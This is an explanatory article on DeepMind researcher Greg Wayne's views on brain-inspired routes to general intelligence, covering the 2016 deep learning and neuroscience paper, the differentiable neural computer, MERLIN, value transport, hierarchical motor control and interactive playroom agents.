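# Greg Wayne's views on brain-inspired routes to general intelligence

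## Who is Greg Wayne, and what did he expect AI to take from neuroscience?

Greg Wayne is a researcher at Google DeepMind who came to machine learning with a background in neuroscience. He earlier worked with the theoretical neuroscientist Larry Abbott on how a neural network can control movement at several levels at once. By 2016 he was at DeepMind in London, where he co-wrote a *Nature* paper on the differentiable neural computer, a neural network with an attached memory store. He then led the paper on MERLIN, an agent that combines memory with prediction, and later co-led Project Astra, a prototype assistant that sees, hears and talks.

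In a 2017 MIT Technology Review profile, *Gregory Wayne, 34*, Caleb Garling traced Wayne's computing ideas to an interest in the connections between neurons and in why certain brain structures give rise to particular sensations, emotions or decisions. Garling wrote that Wayne often repurposes the concepts behind those structures when he designs machines. In December 2024, Wayne was a guest on the *Google DeepMind* podcast, hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry. Google DeepMind's description of the episode, *Project Astra*, gave his title as Director in Research.

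Wayne has given few interviews, and his papers have co-authors (the MERLIN paper has 24 authors in total). He was willing to put his name to the claims in those papers, but they are weaker evidence of his views than his own words would be.

### Some vocabulary

Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network has to learn to make tea. The network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. To train the network, engineers pick a cost function, which is the number a learning system adjusts itself to reduce. Here it might measure how far the tea ends up from the cup.

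The robot could learn by trial and error, with a reward when the tea arrives (reinforcement learning), or by copying recordings of people making tea (imitation learning). Either way, it has to work out which earlier actions or connections caused a later success or failure, a problem called credit assignment. For example, a spill may come from the last tilt of the kettle or from a bad grip twenty seconds before.

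A predictive model estimates what the robot will sense or receive next, such as its camera's view as the kettle tips. An external memory is a store, separate from the network's weights, that the network learns to write to and read from. It could record where the robot last put the sugar. The human counterpart is episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, which in mammals is linked to a brain structure called the hippocampus. The robot also has embodiment, meaning a body, real or simulated, through which it senses and acts.

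A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it does not need a body. A multimodal model handles several kinds of input, such as text, sound and video. General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, as people do, so a robot that could only make tea would lack it, even if it made tea well.

### The 2016 paper

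*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) is the fullest account Wayne has co-written of what AI might take from the brain. It is a long theoretical paper that reports no new experiments. Adam Marblestone was then at the MIT Media Lab and Konrad Kording at Northwestern University. All three contributed ideas and shared the writing, so none of the paper's claims is Wayne's alone.

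Wayne and his two co-authors noted that neuroscientists had catalogued many brain areas, cell types and mechanisms, while machine learning researchers had got most of their results from one principle, choosing a cost function and optimising it. They thought the two fields could be brought together because machine learning was becoming less uniform. Researchers had started to use cost functions that varied across a network and over the course of training, and to build in specialised parts for memory and attention. Wayne and his co-authors suggested that the brain might work in a similar way, and they proposed three hypotheses: the brain optimises cost functions, these functions differ between brain areas and over development, and the optimisation happens within specialised structures that are already in place.

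### The brain as an optimiser

The idea that the brain optimises something is nearly empty on its own, because anyone can invent a cost function after the fact for almost any system that changes over time. Physicists, for example, can describe a falling stone as minimising a quantity called action. Marblestone and colleagues recognised this problem and made a more specific proposal. They proposed that the brain has physical machinery for adjusting individual neurons, many layers deep, so that each contributes to an overall result, and further machinery that sets which cost functions its networks train on.

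Their main example is movement. People tend to move in ways that use little energy and limit the risk of injury, and computer programs that optimise trajectories produce elegant solutions to very complex motor tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because evolution could have made an animal's movements efficient without the animal optimising anything during its own lifetime.

Wayne and his co-authors proposed sharper tests. If experimenters could watch the strengths of many synapses (the connections between neurons) at once, the changes should mostly move in directions that lower the cost, with little circling or drifting. Nobody could monitor that many synapses in 2016. A more practical test was to disturb the system through a brain-machine interface, a device that connects neural activity to a computer, and check whether the brain reorganises as the presumed cost function predicts.

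Wayne and his co-authors thought AI could gain better optimisation from neuroscience. The brain learns with slow, noisy components and often from few examples, so its methods might suggest new learning rules, or hardware that needs less energy. They also expected it to be useful to find out whether the brain does something like backpropagation, the standard method of credit assignment in neural networks. If it does, engineers could study the architectures around it, and if it does not, they could look for the tricks the brain uses to do without it.

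### Could neurons do what backpropagation does?

The main objection to the programme concerns that "if". Many scientists had long thought backpropagation biologically implausible, and Francis Crick had argued this in 1989.

The crudest alternative is to nudge one weight, run the network, and keep the change if the error falls. Trying each weight once in a network with a million weights takes a million runs. Nudging all the weights together is no faster, because each run gives only one number, and the effect of any one weight is lost among the effects of the rest. Nudging neurons instead of weights is still slow, but it reduces this noise, which then grows with the number of neurons rather than the far larger number of synapses.

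Backpropagation gets the whole answer in one backward sweep. Write C for the cost and w for a weight. Training changes w by −η ∂C/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂C/∂w is the rate at which the cost rises as w increases. To find that rate for every weight, the algorithm starts at the output and computes the error e of each layer from the error of the layer above:

e(lower) = Wᵀ e(upper) × f′(lower)

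W is the table of weights from the lower layer to the upper one, Wᵀ is the same table read in reverse, and f′ measures how strongly the lower units respond to a small change in their input. Wᵀ is hard to reconcile with biology. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, so a brain that followed this formula would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that match the forward set, and there is no obvious mechanism to keep the two matched.

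Marblestone and colleagues replied with several mechanisms that might approximate backpropagation closely enough. The most surprising is feedback alignment, developed by Timothy Lillicrap and others, which replaces Wᵀ with fixed random numbers. Under some conditions on the signs and sizes of the connections, the network learns a variety of tasks nearly as well as with true backpropagation. During training, the forward weights shift until the random feedback carries useful information. Another proposal is that a single neuron might hold both its activity and its error, because its input branches have partly independent compartments.

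They also conceded that the proposals had gaps. Feedback alignment doesn't explain how neurons represent an error. Most of the proposals suit networks in which signals pass once from bottom to top, whereas real circuits loop back on themselves and have to learn over time. The usual engineering method for looping networks unrolls the network's history step by step and runs backpropagation through all of it. They considered this implausible in biology. Their alternative, which relates to Wayne's other work, is a memory that lets the system look up the past event that mattered, so it has less need to trace responsibility back through every moment in between.

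Some simpler learning rules, such as strengthening connections between neurons that are active together, need no error signal from above. In their June 2016 preprint, *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording called such local rules "insufficient" to explain how well the brain learns. In the version they published that September, they changed this to "likely insufficient", which suggests that they were not entirely sure.

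Later work has only partly answered the objection to backpropagation in the brain. The 2019 review *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* reports that artificial networks that learn to classify images or to navigate develop units resembling cells in the corresponding brain areas, including grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. This resemblance gives some support to the idea that brains use similar algorithms, but two different learning procedures can arrive at similar representations. The review also still listed how the brain implements backpropagation as a key open question. The objection therefore no longer shows that brains can't use backpropagation, but the evidence is a long way from showing that they do.

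### Many cost functions, arranged by evolution

The claim that cost functions differ across the brain has stronger biological support. Children get few labelled examples. They get plenty of unlabelled experience, but Marblestone and colleagues saw no reason why a generic learning algorithm, however powerful, would extract from it what humans need to know, in the order they need it. They suggested that genes and early learning set up a sequence of simple cost functions, each preparing for the next. A cost function may be much easier to encode in the genome than the finished skill.

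Their best worked example is a computer program by Shimon Ullman and colleagues that learns to recognise hands without labelled pictures. Hands vary too much in appearance to be identified from image statistics alone, but they do move other objects. Ullman's group therefore built in a crude motion detector for "mover" events, and the program learned from the detected examples what hands look like and where on a body to expect them. It then learned to judge the direction of a person's gaze, using the rule of thumb that faces tend to turn towards hands.

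In the program, a learner trained by a crude detector ends up outperforming that detector, because it picks up different cues (appearance and body position) that correct one another. This shows that the method can work. When the paper came out, psychologists were still investigating whether infants use it.

Animals provide more direct evidence. In fruit flies, about twenty types of dopamine neuron carry reward-related signals to separate compartments of one brain structure, where they train separate odour classifiers. This looks a lot like several teaching signals inside one small brain. Indigo buntings memorise the constellations while still in the nest, long before they need them to navigate.

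Wayne and his coauthors expected AI engineers to move away from training a whole system on a single objective. Engineers would instead train parts of a network on different problems, in series and in parallel, and use some networks to produce the cost functions for others. For example, a network that can distinguish a pyramid from a staircase could act as critic for one that learns to construct buildings. Large language models have since become very capable by training on one generic objective, predicting the next word, which counts against the strong form of the argument. Still, developers usually add later training stages with other objectives. The models are also trained on vastly more text than any child hears, so the point about learning from little data still holds.

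### Structures in place before learning starts

Wayne and his co-authors thought that even good cost functions would not be enough if the network they trained was a blank slate. They saw the brain's structures as suited to particular problems, much as a programmer picks a data structure that leaves less to work out. The hippocampus stores single episodes quickly, the cerebellum corrects movements as they happen, and the thalamus seems to route information between areas. The basal ganglia, which help to select actions, have kept their main circuits since the common ancestor of humans and lampreys more than five hundred million years ago. Such structures are older than the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, where much of human learning seems to happen. Wayne and his co-authors speculated that the cortex evolved as a trainable resource and that the older structures help decide when and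 how it trains.

One of their examples, hierarchical control, draws on Wayne's own research. Planning a journey across a city muscle by muscle would be hopeless. In a hierarchy, low levels control muscles, middle levels handle tasks such as moving a limb or crossing a room, and the top level decides where to go. Each level can have its own cost function and timescale, and it gives the level above a simpler system to control. Marblestone and colleagues supported this idea by citing studies of the brain and the neural network demonstration by Wayne and Abbott. Of the views in the joint paper, this is probably the one most traceable to Wayne in particular, though that is an inference from the citation.

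Wayne and his coauthors therefore advised AI builders to study the brain, which "combines a jumble of specialized structures in a way that works". Reinventing that combination from scratch, they argued, would be very hard. They called their proposal "a renewed argument against simple end-to-end training" and placed it in the tradition of Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who pictured the mind as a society of many small processes.

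The theory allows so many optimisation methods, cost functions and structures that it can accommodate nearly any finding. Wayne and his co-authors admitted that they had a framework and no formal specification. They did make one fairly specific prediction, that when a person fails to detect something, the part at fault should change. This would be the feature detectors if the features were too poor, attention if it was in the wrong place, or memory if the person had forgotten something relevant.

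### After 2016

Marblestone later joined DeepMind's neuroscience team. When he spoke at Stanford in 2019, the university listed the 2016 paper as the main reading and the MERLIN paper among the secondary ones. His emphasis seems to have shifted since. According to the first chapter heading of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, "not the architecture". If the heading is fair to him, Marblestone now puts most of the emphasis on the cost functions and much less on the specialised structures, but nothing connects Wayne with that view.

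Wayne was a guest on *AI and neuroscience* (2019), the first episode of DeepMind's podcast, presented by Fry. The other guests were Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and the researchers Matt Botvinick, Jess Hamrick and Koray Kavukcuoglu. The episode's themes included memory, imagination and rewards as ingredients of general intelligence. The only quotation in the video description, about a "virtuous cycle" between neuroscience, cognitive science and AI, is Hamrick's. DeepMind does not attribute any particular statement to Wayne in its descriptions of the episode.

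In *Demis Hassabis*, the last episode of the same DeepMind series, Hassabis argued that the brain is the only existing proof that intelligence is possible. He said AI researchers can use it as a source of ideas and as a check that an idea from engineering deserves more effort. Reinforcement learning passed that check in the 1990s, when scientists found a form of it in the brain. He saw no sense in copying the brain neuron by neuron. The 2016 paper is compatible with this, but its authors wanted far more biological detail than Hassabis asked for, including maps of brain wiring at the nanometre scale.

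By late 2026, Google DeepMind was describing the old relationship between neuroscience and AI as reversed. Its description of a podcast episode with the neuroscience researchers Maria Eckstein and Kim Stachenfeld presented scientists as now using AI to understand the human mind (Google DeepMind, 2026). Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had also wanted neuroscience to learn from machine learning, and they gave those lessons a longer section than the ones machine learning could take from neuroscience.

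## Why did he think an intelligent agent needs memory and prediction?

An animal looking for food can see only what is in front of it, so it often has to act on something it saw earlier. Neural networks in the mid-2010s were poor at this. Between 2016 and 2019, Wayne and his colleagues at DeepMind published three systems to address the problem. They first gave a network somewhere to store information, then found that it was harder to choose what to store and to learn from it later.

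### The differentiable neural computer

An ordinary neural network stores what it knows in its weights, which change slowly over many examples. This suits general facts but not facts about one particular place or day. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a room. A network can learn in its weights that rooms usually have chairs, but it has to store the position of the chair in a particular room elsewhere. The researchers put such details in an external memory, a table of numbers with one entry per row. Alex Graves and Wayne conceived the project together, so its central idea is at least partly Wayne's.

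A normal computer program reads one address at a time. The differentiable neural computer spreads its attention over all the rows and gets back a weighted average:

r = Σ w(i) M(i)

Here M(i) is row i of the memory and w(i) is the share of attention on that row. The network writes in a similar way, by erasing part of a row and adding new numbers to it. Because attention shifts smoothly, a small change in the network's weights makes a small change in its answer. Backpropagation can therefore train the whole system, including its use of memory, from examples of correct answers.

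To find an entry by content, the network produces a key, a list of numbers that describes the content to find. The system scores every row of memory for similarity to the key and gives row i a share of attention proportional to exp(β × similarity). The network sets β, which controls how strongly attention concentrates on the best matches. If three rows score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the best match gets about 98% of the attention when β is 10 and 47% when β is 1. The network can also search with a partial key. In one test about the London Underground, it searched for a connection from Oxford Circus on the eastbound Central line, with the destination left blank, and got back the full entry with Tottenham Court Road filled in.

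A second table records the order in which entries were written, so the network can step through them forwards or backwards. In the same Underground test, one part of the network stepped through the list of instructions while another looked up stations. The system also keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for each row. Writing to a row raises the number, and the network can lower it after reading an entry it no longer needs, which frees the row for reuse.

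Graves and his co-authors trained the system on random networks of points and links, then tested it without retraining on a map of central London's interchange stations, given as an unordered list of 84 connections. The system followed random seven-step journeys with 98.8% accuracy, but it found the shortest route between stations four steps apart only 55.3% of the time. On an invented family tree, it identified four-step relations, such as "maternal great uncle", with 81.8% accuracy. The best comparison network without an external memory, an LSTM (a standard network for sequences), reached only 37% on the easiest stage of training for the journey task. The memory therefore greatly helped the system follow directions through stored facts, but planning a route remained much harder. The problems were also small and artificial, and the system used at most 512 rows of memory.

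Graves and colleagues wrote that they chose this design for "largely" computational reasons, but they also listed parallels with the hippocampus. Some hippocampal synapses can change after a single event, much as the system can store an entry in one step. People asked to recall a list in any order tend to recall items in the order they first saw them, and the system can similarly step through entries in the order it wrote them.

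Wayne and Graves (2016) also wrote a post for DeepMind's website, *Differentiable neural computers*, which is closer to Wayne's own voice than a paper with twenty authors. They began with Plato's comparison of memory to a wax tablet and moved on to Proust, for whom the taste of a cake brought back many childhood associations. They preferred a newer picture, in which people rebuild experiences from parts and use the same memory for different purposes. For example, someone who knows the Underground map can use it to plan a trip or to name the next station north of Moorgate. Wayne and Graves hoped their machine would give neuroscience "a new metaphor", so here they expected AI to contribute ideas to the study of the brain.

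Jay McClelland, a Stanford cognitive scientist, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Deep Mind Boosts Memory to Navigate London Underground*, he instead compared the external memory to the address books and Rolodexes that people once relied on. An address book and a hippocampus have little in common, so the resemblance to either must be fairly loose.

### Why reward alone is a poor teacher of memory

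The 2016 system learned mostly from correct answers, but an agent exploring a building has only occasional rewards to learn from. In the MERLIN paper, *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) argued that a large memory is not much help to such an agent unless the agent stores the right information in the right form. Wayne conceived the project with Timothy Lillicrap, so of the joint papers, this one is probably the best guide to Wayne's views at the time.

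Suppose an agent passes a red door and five minutes later needs to know where it was. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to store the door only if doing so eventually leads to reward. The standard rule changes the agent's weights θ as follows:

Δθ ∝ Σ R(t) ∇ log π(a(t) | h(t))

In this rule, π is the probability of taking action a(t) given the agent's internal state h(t), and R(t) is the total reward from that point on. The rule makes actions more likely if a lot of reward followed them. But to improve how the agent stored the door, training has to trace the effect of a late action back through every step in between. Engineers usually limit this tracing to a fixed window to save computation. In most of the MERLIN experiments the window was 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, so an action five minutes later could not correct how the agent stored the door.

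A longer window takes more computing resources. For an agent to learn from something that happened a day ago, the computer would have to store an exact record of the network's states over 24 hours. Wayne and colleagues thought this was impractical and, in line with the 2016 theory paper, doubted that brains do it.

### How MERLIN uses prediction

Their alternative was to store a compact summary of what the agent senses, whether or not it has led to any reward yet. The agent learns to make good summaries by predicting. At each moment it goes through these steps:

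1. An encoder takes in the camera image, the agent's speed, its last action and reward, and any written instruction. Together these come to roughly ten thousand numbers.
2. The predictor uses its memory of earlier states and actions to guess the next state, z, which is a list of only 100 or 200 numbers. The guess is a probability distribution, called the prior.
3. The predictor corrects the guess using what the agent has just sensed. This gives a second distribution, the posterior, and the predictor draws z from it.
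4. The agent stores z in memory. It later adds a weighted sum of the states that followed, so that the entry for a landmark also holds some information about what lay beyond it.
5. A separate network, the policy, reads z and the memory and picks an action. Reward trains the policy, but its corrections stop there and do not reach the predictor or the memory.

The predictor's cost at each step has two parts:

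cost = −log p(o, R | z) + KL[ q(z | past, o) ‖ p(z | past) ]

The first part measures how badly the system rebuilds the observation o from the summary z, and how badly it predicts the future reward R. The second part measures how far the posterior q moved from the prior p. If z were a single number and both distributions had a spread of 1, this part would be half the squared distance between their centres, so correcting a guess of 0 to 2 would make it 2. Making both parts small pushes the predictor towards detailed summaries that it can anticipate from the past.

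Reward still influences what the agent stores, through the prediction of R. Without that term, z might use its few numbers to encode details irrelevant to reward, such as wallpaper. Wayne and his co-authors tried different weights on the reward term. With a very low weight, the summaries became insensitive to reward, and with a very high one they lost most other sensory detail. The version that predicted images best did not perform best.

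### What MERLIN could do

In the main test, agents had 90 seconds in an unfamiliar virtual maze to reach a goal as many times as they could. After each visit, the software moved them to a random spot. An agent that remembered the layout could get back to the goal faster. The scores are the average number of visits.

| | Standard maze | No skyline | Large maze | Changing doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
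| MERLIN | 40 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| Human testers | 31 | 29 | 19 | 24 |
| External memory trained on reward alone | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |
| No external memory | 24 | 24 | 11 | 19 |

The bottom two rows are the most informative. They are identical, so an external memory that learned only from reward gave the agent no advantage. The comparison with people is weaker evidence because it involved only two professional game testers, who had played the standard version before and had 15 more minutes to practise each task.

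The agents also played the children's card game Memory, with eight pairs of cards face down. MERLIN learned an optimal strategy, while the agents trained on reward alone couldn't solve the game. The training window covered the whole game, so its length can't explain the failure. Reward alone seems too indirect a signal, even when training can trace it back to the start of the game.

One test matches the argument especially closely. The agent collected apples in a T-shaped maze, where it could see an object in each side room. Nothing indicated at that point that the objects would matter later. After collecting more apples in a long corridor, the agent returned to the maze, where the doors were now closed and a glass box showed it which object to find. MERLIN learned to choose the right door, while the agents trained on reward alone did no better than chance.

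Lengthening the window tenfold helped the reward-trained agent with external memory on a few tasks, but the agent never matched MERLIN. The longer window didn't help on a six-minute task in which the agent had to remember hidden platforms in three different mazes.

Wayne and his co-authors also removed parts of MERLIN to see which ones it needed. It did much worse without its memory, and also when it had to predict only the observations or only the reward. Removing the added record of later states did the least harm, lowering final scores modestly and slowing learning. But that record did hold useful information. In a task with good and bad objects, a simple classifier could use it to tell them apart with 93% accuracy, compared with 63% from the original summary alone.

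Letting the policy's corrections flow back into the memory made very little difference. Wayne and colleagues counted this as a success because it meant the memory did not need those corrections. It also means that MERLIN's good performance did not depend on keeping the policy separate from the memory.

### How far the brain guided MERLIN

Brain research influenced MERLIN much more than it did the 2016 system. Wayne and his co-authors named three sources of inspiration. The first was predictive coding, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. The second was Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's theory that the hippocampus compresses what an animal senses and then reconstructs both the input and the expected reward. MERLIN's designers explicitly followed this theory when they made z predict reward. The third was a pair of related models of how the brain links a moment to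 those around it in time. The 2016 paper had mentioned one of these, the temporal context model, only as a parallel.

All three were theories, and MERLIN's success doesn't show that they are true of the brain. It shows that they were useful to engineers.

On 3 May 2018 Wayne gave an invited talk in a Stanford course on computational models of the neocortex, according to Stanford University's *CS379C* (2018). Stanford listed the MERLIN paper as the main reading and his 2016 paper with Marblestone and Kording as a secondary one, then reversed the order for Marblestone's talk the following year. This suggests that by 2018 Wayne was focused more on agents he could build and test than on the general theory, although a reading list is weak evidence.

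At the end of the MERLIN paper, he and his co-authors wrote that memory combined with predictive modelling "will prove essential to future large-scale agent models in AI". They expected the details of their own design to change.

### Using recall to give credit to earlier actions

An agent with a good memory may still not learn which of its earlier actions to repeat. Suppose it picks up a key, spends half a minute collecting apples, and then uses the key to open a door with a reward of 10 behind it. Reinforcement learning systems usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the reward counts for 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7, after 100 steps. After 500 steps (about 33 seconds in these simulations), it counts for only 0.07, so the agent has almost no reason to pick up the key.

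Engineers could set γ to 1, so that delayed rewards count in full. But then every apple in between also counts in full, and if the number of apples varies a lot, the effect of the key is hard to detect. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) showed that when the rewards in between vary a lot, the strength of the learning signal relative to its noise falls roughly in inverse proportion to their variance. Averaging over more attempts helps but slows learning. Wayne was the last of the paper's eight authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

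Their solution, which they called temporal value transport, starts from a simplified version of MERLIN. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the training procedure takes the reward the agent now expects and adds a share of it to the reward recorded for that moment:

new reward(t) = r(t) + α w(t) V

Here r(t) is the original reward at time t, V is the reward the agent expects just after the recall, and w(t) is the share of its attention on time t. The constant α, which they set at 0.9 in one of their main tasks, slightly reduces the value sent back. If the agent at the door expects a reward of 10 and its attention is entirely on the moment when it picked up the key, that moment gets 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9, compared with 0.07 before. If its attention is spread evenly over ten moments, each gets 0.9. These amounts no longer depend on the number of steps in between. Weak recalls have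 no effect, and neither do recalls of the last 1/(1 − γ) steps (100 in this example), because ordinary discounting already handles recent steps. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had suggested a similar use of memory in 2016.

Prediction prompts the recall. An agent at the door needs to remember the key to predict whether a reward is coming. It doesn't need that memory to decide what to do, since walking to the door is the best move with or without a key. At first the agent picks up the key by accident in a few attempts. It then learns to check its memory at the door to improve its prediction. Each check sends value back to the moment it picked up the key, so the agent starts picking up the key on purpose.

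Only the agent with value transport reliably learned to do this. When the apple rewards varied less, an agent that had no external memory and did not discount future rewards learned it too, which shows that storage was not the main obstacle in this task. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up a key, open a door much later to see a coloured square, and later still choose the matching square. The agent with value transport solved this reliably, while the others did no better than chance.

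Hung and colleagues admitted that these tasks were contrived. On ordinary tasks with short delays, value transport mostly made no difference, though it slightly hurt performance on one. It also never took effect in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to stumble on a long sequence of actions before getting any reward. That is a serious limitation, because the method can only pass back a reward the agent has already found by luck.

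People's ability to think back over past actions inspired the problem, but the method was "not intended as a neurobiological model". Hung and his co-authors cited brain evidence in support of the method: rats with damage to the hippocampus become more impulsive and discount later rewards more heavily, and people who are reminded of events they have planned become more willing to wait for a larger payment. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), cited different evidence, including direct connections from dopamine neurons to the hippocampus. Since the evidence changed while the method stayed the same, they were probably comparing the method with the brain rather than deriving it from the brain.

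They also noted that their agent learned slowly, while people can often connect a cause with a distant effect very quickly, though not always correctly. They expected a full explanation of this ability to involve nearly all of human cognition, including planning, abstract reasoning and language.

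## What did he think a body and language add?

An agent in a virtual maze needs only a few simple commands, such as turning or moving forward. A real animal has to coordinate dozens of joints to move the same way, and a person can also ask for directions. Between 2019 and 2022, Wayne and his colleagues worked on agents with more realistic bodies and on agents that could talk with people about a world they shared.

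### Layers of control

The simplest way to control a body is with a "flat" controller, a single network that takes in everything the agent senses and sets every joint. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019) explained in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* why such a controller is hard to train. The network starts by moving each joint at random, and in a humanoid body these movements almost never produce useful behavior. Flat controllers had learned to get simulated humanoids through obstacle courses, but this often took careful task design, and each controller served one narrow goal.

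The three authors argued for the kind of hierarchy described in the 2016 paper, with different information going to each level. The high-level controller receives visual information about the scene and issues an instruction, such as to go left, while the low-level controller receives information about the body and works out the joint movements. The instruction also helps train the low-level controller, which can learn at every step from how far it has strayed off course, even if the task gives a reward only at the end. Because the low-level controller receives no information about the task, engineers can reuse it for other tasks.

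One system that Merel, Wayne and others had built shows how this works:

1. Reinforcement learning trains separate networks to follow short recordings of human movement.
2. One larger network learns to copy them all. It compresses a description of the body's path over the next few moments into a code, z.
3. The low-level part of this network turns z, together with the body's current state, into humanlike movement.
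4. A new high-level controller learns a task by choosing z, and no longer has to choose the force at each joint.

When the new controller acts at random, the body makes random humanlike movements, which are much more likely to achieve something than random twitches.

Most of the brain evidence comes from animals that had lost part of the brain. Cats and dogs without a cortex often behave almost normally after a recovery period. Rats without a motor cortex crossed a stable obstacle course about as well as other rats, but could not adapt quickly when something in it moved unexpectedly. Such damage impairs primates much more. This is good evidence that lower levels can work partly on their own, but it shows less about how the levels communicate. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne left open whether the higher levels send abstract goals, detailed instructions or predictions of what the body should feel.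 They also offered little brain evidence that each level has its own training signal, the part of their scheme closest to the 2016 theory.

### A simulated rat

Researchers can record every neuron and every movement of a simulated animal, which nobody can do with a living one. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built a virtual rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), a camera on its head, and senses of touch, balance and joint position. A single network learned to jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. It had to infer the task from what it saw. Wayne helped conceive the project, but others built the rat, trained it, analysed it and drafted the paper.

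The network had a core, which learned to predict reward, and a policy, which chose movements. Activity in the core changed over one to ten seconds and differed a lot between tasks. Activity in the policy changed within a second and stayed fairly similar when the rat ran or spun in different tasks. When the researchers froze 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer at their average activity, they disrupted a spinning jump. When they froze units in the core the same way, the rat could still jump but sometimes missed its target.

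This resembles the layered control in the review. But the researchers designed the core and the policy as separate parts with different training signals, so the network didn't learn that division.

A 2024 *Nature* paper from Harvard and DeepMind, with Wayne as the eighth of ten authors, compared a virtual rat with real ones. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024), the researchers recorded the movements of real rats in detail and trained a network to make the virtual body follow them. The network learned inverse dynamics, which means working out the forces needed to produce a desired movement. It could also imitate behaviours that were not in its training.

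The team then compared activity inside the network with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum, a part of the basal ganglia. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review from Yale, that the network's activity fitted the recordings better than alternative accounts of what the neurons represent. A software bug had left many usable neurons out of the original analysis. In *Author Correction*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) raised the totals from 1,249 to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, but the size of the effects barely changed.

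The match supports the idea that these two regions do something like inverse dynamics. It does not show that they work the way the network does, since two systems that produce the same movements could develop similar activity for other reasons. The virtual rat had no muscles and moved its joints directly, and Almani and colleagues thought it unclear how much such anatomical detail matters. The network also only followed movements that the researchers gave it. The Harvard Gazette described letting the virtual animal solve tasks by itself as a possible next step. The study is therefore evidence about how brains control movement, but provides little evidence about whether general intelligence needs a body.

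### The playroom

Wayne and his colleagues made that broader argument in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020). Wayne led the work with Timothy Lillicrap, and the two were its corresponding authors, so it is fairly good evidence of his views at the time. The paper argues that as humans evolved, living in large groups favoured people with social and linguistic abilities, which make up much of human intelligence. It concludes that researchers who want humanlike AI should study how people act in the world and with one another, as well as how they think.

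The agents acted in a simulated playroom with toys and furniture in random positions. To collect training data, the researchers put pairs of people in the same simulated room. One person, the setter, received a prompt, such as one to ask for an object, then looked around and typed a request. The other, the solver, carried it out or, if it was a question, answered it. The researchers used 24 basic prompts, which people turned into 320,144 different requests over 610,608 episodes, each up to two minutes long.

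Abramson and colleagues could not write a program to judge whether a solver had met any possible request. People could judge, but an untrained agent succeeds so rarely that they might have to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing one to reward. The researchers therefore decided to start with imitation and add human feedback once the agents were good enough to benefit from it.

The imitation cost is:

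cost = −Σ log π(a(t) | o(≤t))

Here a(t) is what the person did at time t, o(≤t) is everything seen and read up to then, and π is the probability the agent gave to the person's action. An action to which the agent gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. Language models train on much the same loss, but they predict the next piece of text instead of the next action.

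Plain imitation has a weakness. One clumsy move can put the agent in a situation that no person in the recordings ever got into, where it is more likely to make another mistake. In theory the resulting losses can grow with the square of an episode's length. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a stretch of behaviour came from a person. The agent practised in the playroom and received this reward:

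reward = −log(1 − D)

The agent got a reward of 2.3 if the discriminator was 90% sure it was watching a person, and 0.11 if it was only 10% sure. This taught the agent to return to situations people would normally be in. The agent also learned to act as setter, so two copies could practise together. In half the practice episodes, the researchers replayed a real person's request, because the agent's own requests were often useless early in training.

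People then watched recordings of each version as solver and judged whether it had done what the setter asked:

| Solver | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation, without vision or without language | under 5% |
| Imitation only | 20% |
| Imitation, with extra training to link words and images | 37% |
| The same, with practice and the discriminator | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human requests | 57% |
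| People | over 90% |

In live sessions with people, the best agent succeeded 59% of the time. The judging was somewhat subjective. Even when people did the tasks, individual judges agreed with the majority verdict only about 88% of the time.

The agents could also combine things they had learned separately. The researchers removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck appeared, and the agent still learned to lift orange ducks almost as well as one trained on everything. This is a modest kind of generalisation, because the agent had seen plenty of other ducks and other orange objects. Training on other kinds of request also helped. An agent trained only on an eighth of the data on placing objects reached 7% of full performance, while one that also trained on all the other requests reached 60%.

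### More data, then human feedback

A year later, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team moved the work to a larger "playhouse" with several rooms (*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021). People played in it for a total of 2.94 years, in five-minute episodes. The team dropped the discriminator and trained the agent by imitation and by having it judge whether an image and a piece of language belonged together. The new agent succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 59%, because the setting had changed and the people were not trying to trip the agent up.

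This agent also used a form of layered control. Its high-level part took in a new observation 3.75 times a second, and its low-level part produced eight sets of movements before the next observation. The team found that this improved performance, which gives some support to the 2019 argument in an agent that also had to understand language.

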